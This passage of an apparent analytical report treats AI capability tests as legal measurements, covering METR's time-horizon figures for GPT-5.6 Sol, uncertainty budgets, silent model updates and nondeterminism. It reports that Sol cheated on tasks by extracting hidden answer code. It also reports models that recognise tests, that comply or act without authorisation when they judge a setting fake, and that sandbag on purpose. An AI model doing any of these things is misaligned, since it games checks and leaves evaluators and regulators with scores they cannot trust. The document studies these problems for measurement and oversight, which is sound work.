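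Desai and colleagues caution that one general ability may drive scores on nearly everything, and their analysis doesn't remove its influence. So the data don't prove that reasoning tests and knowledge tests measure the same thing, but they do suggest that a law with separate thresholds for the two would need better instruments. By contrast, benchmarks for refusing harmful requests and benchmarks for refusing harmless ones gave clearly different, roughly opposite rankings, as their designers intended.

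Jo and Wilson want evaluators to state their assumptions because people reuse scores in places the designers never considered, and a legal threshold would be such a place. They accept, up to a point, two arguments for worrying less about what a test measures. One is that benchmarks are engineering aids, useful because they are quick and simple. The other is that a score only has to predict what happens in the real world. The second argument is more tempting for a regulator, since a test that reliably forecast serious attacks would be valuable whatever it measured. For rare disasters, though, there may be almost no cases against which to check the forecasts.

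### The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

Perrier argues that what counts as AI capability depends on the measuring operations and scales people choose. This became a practical problem for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. METR wanted to find the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts.

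Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same type of scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. On one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR then calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | What the figure describes |
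|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | How often the model succeeds within the rules |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | How often it succeeds when it doesn't cheat |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – | How often it gets a pass by any means |

The choice also affects how Sol compares with its competitors. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would look far ahead of Opus 4.6, but the tasks in the suite take people a day at most, and METR considers 270 hours well outside the range it can measure reliably.

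More honest attempts would narrow the middle interval, which is so wide partly because leaving out the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. But they would not make the three figures agree. Suppose that on tasks of a certain length a model solves 40% honestly, cheats on 40% and fails the other 20%. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% if the tester drops those attempts (40 out of the remaining 60). More runs would make each percentage more precise without closing the gaps between them. Tasks of that length would lie beyond the model's 50% horizon under METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, and within it under the other two.

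The right figure depends on what the regulator wants to know. A company that plans to use the model for legitimate work cares about success within the rules. Someone worried about hacking might reasonably count the cheating, since finding a security flaw in a test environment is a kind of hacking, but copying an answer key doesn't show that the model could have done the task. If a cheating attempt is scored as a failure, it remains unknown whether the model could have succeeded honestly.

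METR's standard rule gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, and that would be the correct value if the time horizon were defined purely by the procedure. But METR declined to treat any of the figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. METR evidently wants its number to reflect something more than the output of its procedure. It also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often models cheat. If so, changing one sentence in the instructions might have moved the result by hours.

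If a law had set a threshold of 50 hours, Sol would have been under it by METR's standard rule and over it by either of the other two rules. The developer and the regulator could each have gone to court with a favorable result from the same runs. A legislature could avoid this by deciding in advance how to treat cheating, or it could copy R 126, which cancels a breath test when alcohol in the mouth may have spoiled it. Cancelling a test would need to have some consequence, or a model that cheated enough would never have a valid result. British drink-driving law already addresses this problem by making it an offence to refuse the test without a reasonable excuse.

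## Stating the uncertainty of a test score

Even if a legislature settled in advance how a test should count cheating, a regulator would still need to know how wrong the score might be. Under METR's standard rule, GPT-5.6 Sol's score had a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Anyone who relied on that interval in court would have to explain which sources of error it includes and omits.

Metrologists have had a common method for stating uncertainty since the 1990s, the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, or GUM. Before that, national laboratories calculated uncertainty in different ways. Almost all of the 21 laboratories that had answered a survey by early 1979 wanted a common procedure, but they disagreed on which one. The GUM's main text is now JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), and the newest introduction to the series is JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty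 in measurement* (2023).

### The GUM method

Under the GUM, a laboratory lists everything that could affect the result, estimates how much uncertainty each source adds, combines the estimates into one figure, and reports a range. Suppose a cook weighs a bag of flour ten times and the readings have a standard deviation of 3 grams. The standard uncertainty of their average is 3/√10, or about 1 gram. This is a Type A evaluation because it comes from a statistical analysis of repeated measurements.

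The readings can't show whether the scale itself is off. According to the manual, its error is at most 5 grams either way. If every error in that range is equally likely, the standard uncertainty is 5/√3, or about 2.9 grams. This is a Type B evaluation, which uses knowledge other than the readings, such as a calibration certificate, a handbook or experience.

The cook combines the uncertainties from independent sources by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root, which gives about 3 grams. Multiplying this by a coverage factor, usually 2, gives an expanded uncertainty of about 6 grams, and the report must state the factor. Weighing the bag another hundred times would hardly change this figure because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the scale.

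The GUM treats Type B evaluations as equal to Type A evaluations, although Type B can look like guesswork by comparison. A standard deviation calculated from ten readings is itself uncertain by about 24%, so a well-founded judgement may be just as reliable.

The GUM requires the person measuring to correct any known error and then include only the doubt about that correction in the uncertainty. An error that nobody has noticed can't be included. JCGM warns against omitting any significant source of uncertainty, because the omission can make results incompatible, break a chain of traceability or lead to a wrong decision about whether a product meets its specification.

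The GUM's main text concerns well-defined physical quantities that have essentially one value, so applying it to an AI model extends it somewhat beyond that scope. But JCGM's introduction also counts computational processes as measurement, and the arithmetic doesn't require the quantity to be a mass or a length.

### Sources of error in a capability test

A GUM-style list for a capability test would have at least seven entries.

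| Source | Effect on the score | How a laboratory could estimate it | Does more data reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Another 200 questions would give another score | Type A, from the spread of results across questions | Yes, if the new questions are a fair draw |
| Run-to-run variation | The model solves a task on one attempt and fails it on the next | Type A, from repeated attempts | Yes, with more attempts |
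| Prompt wording | A rephrased instruction raises or lowers the score | Type A with several wordings, otherwise Type B | Only with more wordings |
| Scaffold | Some tools and prompts suit a model better than others | Type A with several scaffolds, usually Type B | Only with more scaffolds |
| Grader error | Right answers fail and wrong ones pass | Type A, from a sample that experts have also marked | No, but a correction can |
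| Faulty questions | A wrong answer key fails correct answers | A review of the questions | No, someone has to repair or remove them |
| Under-elicitation | The model could do more than the testers got out of it | Type B, from experience with similar models | No |

Errors from the choice of questions and run-to-run variation are mostly random, so they shrink with more questions and runs. Grader error, faulty questions and under-elicitation are mostly biases, which shift the score in the same direction every time. Adding questions makes the score more precise but does not remove these biases.

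Prompt wording and scaffold can introduce either random or systematic error. A laboratory that tries ten wordings can treat them as a sample and average over them, but one that uses a single wording has a fixed error of unknown size. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by Princeton researchers, quotes NIST's draft guideline on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, on this problem. According to the draft, the statistical analysis may not account for prompt format or task conditions, yet these "may introduce random or systematic variations".

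A laboratory can at least partly correct the bias caused by grader error. Suppose a model solves 55% of the tasks, and the grader wrongly fails 10% of right answers and wrongly passes 5% of wrong ones. The reported score will be 0.55 × 0.90 + 0.45 × 0.05, or about 51.8%, however many tasks the laboratory adds. If the laboratory knows both error rates, it can recover the true score by subtracting 0.05 from the reported score and dividing by 1 − 0.10 − 0.05. In practice, it will estimate the rates from a few hundred expert-marked answers, and the uncertainty of those estimates belongs in the uncertainty budget.

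A laboratory should keep faulty questions out of its uncertainty budget if it can. Under the GUM, a stated uncertainty is not meant to cover mistakes, and a wrong answer key is a mistake. If the key is wrong for 10 of 200 questions, a model that answers every question correctly will score no more than 95%.

### A worked budget

If a model solves 55% of 200 questions, with one attempt at each, the first entry in the score's uncertainty budget is √(0.55 × 0.45/200), or 3.5 percentage points. Because each question had only one attempt, this figure already includes run-to-run variation, and a separate row for it would count that variation twice.

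Experts re-marked a sample of the answers and found about as many wrong passes as wrong fails. The score therefore needs no correction, but the small sample leaves a standard uncertainty of 2 points. Based on earlier tests, the laboratory judges that a different wording or scaffold would typically change the score by 3 points. The last column of the table shows the uncertainty budget for ten times as many questions with the same re-marked sample.

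| Source | 200 questions | 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions and run-to-run variation | 3.5 points | 1.1 points |
| Grader error | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| Prompt wording and scaffold | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Combined standard uncertainty | 5.0 points | 3.8 points |
| Expanded uncertainty (factor of 2) | 10 points | 7.5 points |

With 200 questions, the laboratory would report 55% ± 10 points, a range of 45% to 65%. Using ten times as many questions would cut the first entry, the uncertainty from sampling questions, by two thirds, but would cut the expanded uncertainty by only a quarter. Even with unlimited questions, the expanded uncertainty would stay above 7 points. To reduce it much further, the laboratory would have to test more wordings and scaffolds and have experts mark more answers.

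An error bar that covers only the choice of questions would be 7 points with 200 questions and 2.2 points with 2,000, against a full expanded uncertainty of 7.5. Such an error bar therefore becomes more misleading as the benchmark grows.

The budget also assumes that the tasks are independent. If the 200 tasks were 40 groups of five near-copies, and the model always solved either all or none of the tasks in a group, the laboratory would have 40 independent results instead of 200. The first entry in the budget would be 7.9 points.

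This budget omits under-elicitation because it doesn't fit easily. Suppose experienced engineers believe that more work on the scaffold would add between 0 and 12 points, so that all the doubt is on one side. The GUM suggests moving the estimate to the middle of the range, here by adding 6 points, and including a standard uncertainty of 12/√12, or about 3.5 points. The result would be 61% ± 12 points.

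The arithmetic is correct, but a developer would surely object to 6 extra points for work that nobody did. If the regulator writes the elicitation effort into the definition of the measurand, the problem no longer appears in the uncertainty budget, though it still exists.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The first row of the budget has had the most careful statistical work. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in February 2026 as AI 800-3, finds that some ways of calculating benchmark results produce invalid uncertainty estimates or make assumptions that evaluators haven't recognised. One cause is that evaluators report a single accuracy figure without deciding whether it describes the questions in the benchmark (benchmark accuracy) or the wider population of similar questions (generalized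 accuracy).

Two hypothetical models show why the choice changes the error bar. Both score 50% on the same 200 questions. Model A always solves the same 100 and fails the rest, while Model B has an even chance on every question.

Model A's benchmark accuracy is 50% with no uncertainty, because every repeat of the test gives the same result. Its generalized accuracy has a standard uncertainty of 3.5 points because a different set of 200 questions might contain more of the kind it can solve. Repeated attempts at the same questions won't reduce this uncertainty.

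Model B's score has a standard uncertainty of 3.5 points with one attempt per question and 1.1 points with ten. These figures are the same under either definition because all questions are equally difficult for Model B.

Most models fall between these extremes. With n questions and K attempts at each, the squared standard uncertainty of benchmark accuracy is W/(nK), where W is the variance of a model's results on a single question, averaged over the questions. For generalized accuracy it is S/n + W/(nK), where S is the variance of the model's success rate across questions. Extra attempts at each question shrink only W/(nK), so reducing S/n requires more questions.

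Evaluators often use a simpler formula, the standard deviation of the results divided by √n. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of AI 800-3, the resulting intervals are valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. A method NIST calls "regression-free" corrects this. It still averages the scores, but it calculates the interval separately for each kind of accuracy and makes use of repeated attempts.

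Keller and colleagues tried the methods on simulated data and on real results from 22 leading language models, accessed through the developers' online interfaces. The three benchmarks were GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a test in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the intervals for generalized accuracy were wider than those for benchmark accuracy, as they should be. NIST points out that two models may therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population of questions. A developer could be right to advertise a lead on GPQA-Diamond but have no good evidence that its model leads on similar questions.

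### The mixed model and its assumptions

AI 800-3 also demonstrates a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a technique long used in other fields but rarely in AI evaluation. A simple version uses the earlier formula from item response theory with a = 1, so the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty. The analyst assumes that the difficulties are random draws from a bell curve, then fits the abilities and the spread of the curve to all the data together.

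To estimate generalized accuracy, the analyst averages the predicted success rate over the whole curve. In the earlier example, a model with an ability of 1 solved about 73% of tasks of difficulty 0. If difficulties are centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 2, its generalized accuracy is lower, at about 65%, because easier tasks can raise its success rate by at most 27 percentage points, while harder ones can lower it by up to 73.

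NIST finds that a well-specified GLMM gives about the same estimates of generalized accuracy as the regression-free method, with narrower intervals. This extra precision depends on extra assumptions. The simple version above assumes that the bell curve has roughly the right shape, that the questions are independent of each other once their difficulty is known, and that one ability per AI model is enough. NIST notes that, unlike the simpler methods, GLMMs offer some ways to check such assumptions.

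Neither method can correct for a biased sample of questions, and few of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used any random sampling.

Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond had higher fitted difficulties for the 22 models than physics or biology questions. But the question writers' difficulty labels, which ranged from "undergrad - hard" to "expert", were only weakly related to the fitted difficulties. NIST suggests that different questions may be difficult for people and for AI models, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. Either would be a problem for a law that set its threshold at "expert-level" questions.

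GLMMs can also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on a single question. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks: "Penguins in a Table", which consists of word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether logical statements are valid. The models were more consistent on each question in the penguin task than on the logic task, but their results varied more from one question to the next. Their results were therefore more like Model A's on the penguin task and more like Model B's on the logic task.

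### Small samples

Putting error bars on AI test scores is fairly new. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Evan Miller, 2024) recommends it, along with t-tests, which check whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) accepts these methods as a starting point but argues that they need more data than many tests provide, with a rule of thumb of at least 20 to 30 results per group. The cost of data matters at the UK AI Security Institute, where the *HiBayES* team works, because a single task for an AI agent can use hundreds of dollars' worth of computing.

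When a model fails a new hacking task five times out of five, the usual formula gives a success rate of 0% with zero uncertainty, which is not credible after only five attempts. HiBayES (short for hierarchical Bayesian modelling) uses information from related tasks, which statisticians call partial pooling. The analyst also states a prior, a range of values considered plausible before seeing the data.

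Suppose the model solves similar tasks about 30% of the time, and the analyst weights that knowledge as ten earlier attempts. The five failures then lower the estimate from 30% to 20% (3 successes in 15), with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 43%. The interval is wide, but it represents the uncertainty after five failures better than zero plus or minus zero does.

With a prior of 10% instead of 30%, the same five failures would give an estimate of about 7%. A developer and a regulator could easily disagree about which prior to use. Luettgau and colleagues reply that others can criticize a stated prior, whereas the assumptions in conventional methods are hidden. They recommend using mild priors and checking what each one implies before fitting the data. This is a good answer for research, but for legal use an authority would have to fix the prior in advance, along with the rest of the procedure.

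Another drawback of partial pooling is that it can understate dangerous capabilities. It pulls unusual results towards the average of their group, which usually improves the estimates. But a regulator wants to find a model that is poor at most hacking tasks and exceptionally good at one, and if the model made few attempts at that task, pooling would make the result look less exceptional.

In another HiBayES example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Averaging over all the questions gives about 78%, because there are about five times as many reasoning questions. HiBayES treats coding and reasoning as equally important, so it places overall performance about halfway between the two subjects' scores. A laboratory could get much the same result by averaging the two percentages, although Luettgau and colleagues doubt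 that its standard error would be reliable. Whether the subjects deserve equal weight is more a question of definition than of statistics, since it depends on what the regulator means by overall performance.

Luettgau and colleagues also tested four models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants, with ten attempts per task. On most tasks, the models either passed all ten attempts or failed all ten. Ordinary binomial models, which use one success rate for all attempts of the same kind, fit such data badly. A beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate and allows many of those rates to lie near 0 or 1, fit clearly better.

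Ten identical results on one task carry little more information than one, so error bars that treat them as independent are too narrow. If a model scored 50% over 165 tasks with ten attempts at each, treating the 1,650 results as independent would give a standard uncertainty of 1.2 percentage points. If the model passed all ten attempts at some tasks and failed all ten at the others, the correct standard uncertainty for generalized accuracy would be 3.9 points.

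One HiBayES rule seems unsafe for regulators to use. Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as equivalent when the narrower of their 95% intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. If a laboratory ran very few tests on a new model, its interval would be very wide and could easily contain the interval of an older, harmless model. The lack of data would then count as evidence that the new model was no more capable than the older one.

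The evidence so far favours the simple formula for generalized accuracy on large benchmarks with independent questions, and a hierarchical model for small, expensive tests of AI agents. Neither method's interval covers grader error, faulty questions or poor elicitation unless the analyst adds a term for them. Luettgau and colleagues show how to include prompts and scaffolds as separate sources of variation, but this works only if the laboratory has tested more than one of each.

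### What an average can hide

Even a complete uncertainty budget describes only the uncertainty of an average score, and two models with the same average may behave very differently. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, repeating each task five times. They used twelve metrics to assess how consistent the AI agents were, how well they handled changed conditions, whether they could predict their own failures and how much harm those failures caused.

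According to the *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, which summarises the study, the same agent often got different results on the same task under identical conditions. Agents often handled real technical faults well, such as a service that stopped responding, but a harmless rewording of the instructions could make them fail. Most could not predict which tasks they would get right. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly.

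The Princeton researchers call their findings preliminary and note that they used a limited set of benchmarks. Their comment also gives no figure for how often results changed between runs. It is therefore better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is. Still, the finding about rewording suggests that a laboratory shouldn't set the prompt row of its budget to zero without checking.

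The study also shows that faulty questions can distort some measurements more than others. An agent that confidently gives a right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. When the researchers limited τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, to tasks without known grading errors, scores for predicting failure improved for almost every agent.

Models A and B show why consistency matters to a regulator. A company that wants to automate a job would prefer Model A, because it can learn which tasks the model fails and give those to people. If an attacker can try each task ten times, Model A still solves only half the tasks, while Model B has a 99.9% chance of solving any given task at least once. Both models average 50%, and the uncertainty of that average could be tiny given enough attempts on enough questions.

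Where a phenomenon can be represented only as a distribution of values, the GUM requires measuring the quantities that describe the distribution. A laboratory could therefore report the average together with the shares of tasks that the model solved on every attempt, on only some attempts and on none, each with its own uncertainty. For Model A, the shares would be 50%, 0% and 50%. For Model B, with ten attempts per task, nearly every task would fall in the middle group.

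## Models that change between tests, between runs and under observation

The uncertainty of a score applies to the model as it was when the laboratory tested it. A model sold under the same name may now have different parameters or a different safety filter, whereas a brass kilogram weight that passed inspection last spring almost certainly still weighs a kilogram. The model's answers can also vary between identical runs, and its behaviour can shift when the situation looks like a test.

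### New versions and silent updates

Developers usually sell access to a model through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers. The customer picks a model by name but can't see which files produce the answers. Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) made this problem widely known. It found large changes on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the most quoted result, GPT-4 went from nearly always right to nearly always wrong about whether a number is prime.

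Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton objected that the test had used only prime numbers. The March version tended to answer "prime" whatever the number was, and the June version tended to answer "not prime". On their reading, GPT-4's behavior had changed, but it had not lost an ability, because it never had one. The objection matters a great deal for a capability threshold but less for a certificate, because the old score no longer described the model on sale, whatever the reason.

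Chen and colleagues also measured how often one version contradicted itself when asked the same question again. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports the rates as 2.8% and 7.0%. Anyone looking for drift needs such a baseline. If an unchanged model answers 7% of questions differently the second time, a laboratory that finds 6% of answers changed after two months has no evidence of an update.

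Later studies of drift have a similar weakness. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under an API name that OpenAI can point at a newer version without telling anyone. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that none of the drift studies it reviews, including this one, states its resolution, the smallest change it could have detected.

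### Faults on the server

A model can get worse while its weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that degraded some of Claude's answers between August and early September 2025. The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of these requests from 5 August, rising to 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among servers. The second occasionally made the software choose very unlikely words, such as Thai words in an English answer. The third was a compiler bug that could exclude the most probable next word.

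Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the effect on a score could be very small. If 0.8% of 1,000 single-question tests went to the wrong server and all of those failed as a result, the score would fall by less than a point, well within a realistic error bar. In the worst hour, it could have fallen by up to 16 points. Long tasks were more likely to be affected, because later requests in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server.

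The faults also differed between sellers. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Laboratories that tested "Claude Sonnet 4" through different sellers that August were testing slightly different systems, and none of them could have known. On 12 September, Anthropic announced on its status page that it had found the causes (*Model output quality*, 2025). It published the full account five days later, about six weeks after the first fault began.

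### Auditing an API from outside

A laboratory can check statistically whether an API serves the stated model. Using the method in *Model Equality Testing* (Gao et al., 2024), it runs a trusted copy of the model many times on a set of prompts, sends the same prompts to the API, and tests whether both sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same source. Because answers vary even when the model is the same, evidence of a different model has to come from a shift in the overall distribution of answers rather than from one unusual answer.

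The researchers tried candidate tests on a million answers from five models. Some answers came from quantized copies, which store each weight with fewer digits to save memory, and others from watermarked copies, whose word choices contain a hidden statistical pattern. In summer 2024, the team examined 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's original weights.

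*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the method to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. It also uses fingerprinting, which identifies a model from its characteristic answers to chosen questions. One reseller's versions of GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from the official models under both methods.

These audits are better suited to giving inspectors leads than to proving a case in court. At the 5% significance level that the shadow-API audit used, a faithful service fails one test in 20, so an inspector who ran 32 such tests on honest sellers would expect one or two false alarms. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns that a pass covers only the samples tested and doesn't certify faithful serving. If the developer keeps the weights secret, an outside laboratory can compare this month's answers with last month's, but it has no trusted copy of the certified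 model to check them against.

### What counts as the same model

Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two products, but they have identical weights, according to its *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September. Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is available to vetted customers and relaxes some of these safeguards. When Fable's filters detect a risky request, they can hand the conversation to another model. Anthropic tested this arrangement with Claude Opus 4.8 taking over after cybersecurity blocks and Claude Opus 5 after biology blocks. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the earlier Fable 5 also passed risky requests to Opus 4.8.

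A hacking test run through Fable could therefore measure Opus 4.8 instead. The two products also differed on Terminal-Bench 4.0, an ordinary benchmark of 66 engineering and science tasks, where Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. The gap is about twice its standard error, which is more than chance would usually produce, though chance could still explain it. The safeguards may also have interrupted some tasks, since the set includes computational biology, but Anthropic gives no cause for the gap.

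If a law sets its threshold for models, Fable and Mythos count as one model, and the Mythos score is the better guide because a thief who copied the weights would not have to copy the filters. If the law sets its threshold for products, they count as two, and each needs its own test. Both approaches are reasonable, but the legislature has to choose one. Anthropic chooses case by case, testing Mythos to see what the weights can do and Fable to see what the public gets.

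The EU has made part of this choice in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under the guidelines, a provider can't avoid the "systemic risk" category by pointing to its safeguards. They also define a model broadly. It begins with the large pre-training run that builds its general abilities, and it remains the same model whatever the provider does to it afterwards, before or after release.

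A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If the company can't determine or estimate that original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that this test never applies to the original provider.

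The European Commission treats a model modified by another company as new only if the extra training reaches a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the company could use almost 10²⁵ more without creating a new model, yet the EU presumes that a model trained from scratch with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk. Computing is easy to count, but the Commission uses it only as a proxy for a significant change in generality, capabilities or risk. A small amount of extra training, far below the one-third threshold, can remove a model's refusals.

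The broad definition suits its purpose. A provider shouldn't be able to shed its duties by renaming an update, and it must go on assessing the risks for as long as the model exists. But the definition would not work for a test certificate. If the March and June versions of GPT-4 came from the same pre-training run, the guidelines would treat them as one model, and a certificate for March would cover June. (The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.)

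The table compares the legal answer with the response that a testing authority might choose.

| Change | Same weights? | Same model under the EU guidelines? | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer trains the model further after release | No | Yes | Short comparison test, then a full test if the scores move |
| The developer quantizes the weights | No | Yes | Short comparison test |
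| The developer relaxes a safety filter | Yes | Yes | New test of the product |
| A server fault spoils some answers | Yes | Yes | Checks on the live service |
| Another company retrains it with 5% of the original computing | No | Yes | Short comparison test, then a full test if the scores move |
| Another company retrains it with 40% of the original computing | No | No | Full test |

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, address change more fully. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that systems already in service when those rules start to apply, in December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type, fall under them only after significant design changes. That gives companies a reason to describe their updates as minor. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) adds that repurposing a system for a high-risk area can create new duties,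 and this may require no change to the system's files.

### Identifying what was tested

A certificate should identify the tested system precisely enough for an inspector to recognise it later. The developer could compute a hash of the weights in front of an inspector, as with the sealed software of a breath analyser, without the files leaving the building. The hash should also cover the filters, standing instructions and serving software, because the difference between Fable and Mythos lies outside the weights, as did the faults of 2025. A matching hash shows only that the right files exist, so the authority would still need outside checks to show that the public service runs them.

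Version pinning would also help. A dated model name would always refer to the same files, so a laboratory could repeat a test months later. Developers could give notice before every planned change, but the live service would still need checks for faults, which nobody can announce in advance.

A full test after every small patch would be expensive and probably pointless. The authority could run a short comparison test whenever the hash changes, and order a full one only if the results differ by more than the model's known run-to-run variation. The Commission's guidelines already contain a similar trigger. A provider that has persuaded the Commission that its model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk category must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially.

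### Identical prompts, different answers

Models choose their words partly at random, so a laboratory that sends the same prompt twice will usually get two different answers, even with exactly the right files. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the model's most probable token (a word or piece of a word), so identical prompts should produce identical answers, but in practice the answers often still differ.

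The reason is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting the two large numbers first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

A language model adds long lists of numbers for every token it produces, and the order in which it adds them depends on how busy the server is. Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch size affects how the software splits the long sums into pieces. Each way of splitting a sum rounds a little differently. This usually changes nothing visible, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can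 reverse their ranking, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word.

In a September 2025 post that Willison (2025) quotes at length, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued that varying batch size is the main reason identical runs produce different outputs. Engineers had often blamed parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs, but that all 1,000 matched when the software added numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Morph puts the overhead for full determinism at about 34%, so a ten-hour test would take more than thirteen hours.

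Morph sells a model for editing code, where any unexpected difference is a bug. For a capability test, the figure of 80 sounds worse than it is, because many of the outputs may differ only in phrasing and would get the same mark.

Batch size can also expose real errors. In December 2024 Anthropic found that one type of server occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, because two parts of the calculation used different precision and ranked different tokens first. The company added a workaround, and removing it in August 2025 exposed the compiler bug described earlier. That bug sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. A laboratory that ran its tests when traffic was low might never have encountered it.

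A deterministic run is easier to defend on appeal than an ordinary one, but it isn't more accurate. If a model solves a task in half of its ordinary attempts, a deterministic test will give the same result every time, either a pass or a fail. The regulator would learn more from ten ordinary attempts. The deterministic version also differs slightly from the software that customers use.

Run-to-run variation is sometimes a minor source of error, as on the GAIA tasks that models mostly either passed every time or failed every time. Anthropic found a similar pattern on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks. On about two thirds of them, a given model succeeded either at least 80% or at most 20% of the time.

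A laboratory that holds the model's weights can use deterministic software to settle disputes, because a second laboratory with the same files, software and hardware should get the same text, and any difference shows that something has changed. A laboratory that works through an API can't control how its requests are batched, so it should repeat each task, report the spread of results and keep a complete record of every attempt. In both cases, the official score should come from repeated runs at the settings that customers use.

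### Models that recognise a test

Unlike the length of a steel rod, a language model's behaviour may change when it is measured, because test tasks often look artificial. Researchers use the term *evaluation awareness* when a model shows signs of treating a situation as a test. The easiest sign to count is a remark to that effect in the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the rate of evaluation awareness ranged from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental run. Such a wide range would make it hard to state a single awareness rate on a certificate.

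Counting a model's written remarks about being tested probably misses some cases. Anthropic has a tool that translates a model's internal activity into English, and its researchers applied it to records from an early version of Mythos 5.1. One was a simulated conversation in which the model spent many months supporting a user who had become dependent on it. The model handled the conversation well and nobody mentioned a test, but at several points the tool's output described "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated".

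This evidence is only suggestive. The tool's sentences are interpretations that could be wrong. The researchers also worked mostly from records that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so their examples can't show how common the effect is.

Awareness doesn't always make a model look better. In other records, the tool's output suggested that the model treated the environment as fake but still complied with a request it was supposed to refuse or took an action nobody had authorised. A tester can't correct for awareness with a fixed allowance if the error can go in either direction.

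Most of these examples concern conduct, such as whether a model refuses a request, and provide little evidence of how well it can do a difficult task. But experiments have also shown that some models deliberately score below their ability when the situation gives them a reason to.

### Volkswagen and the case for field checks

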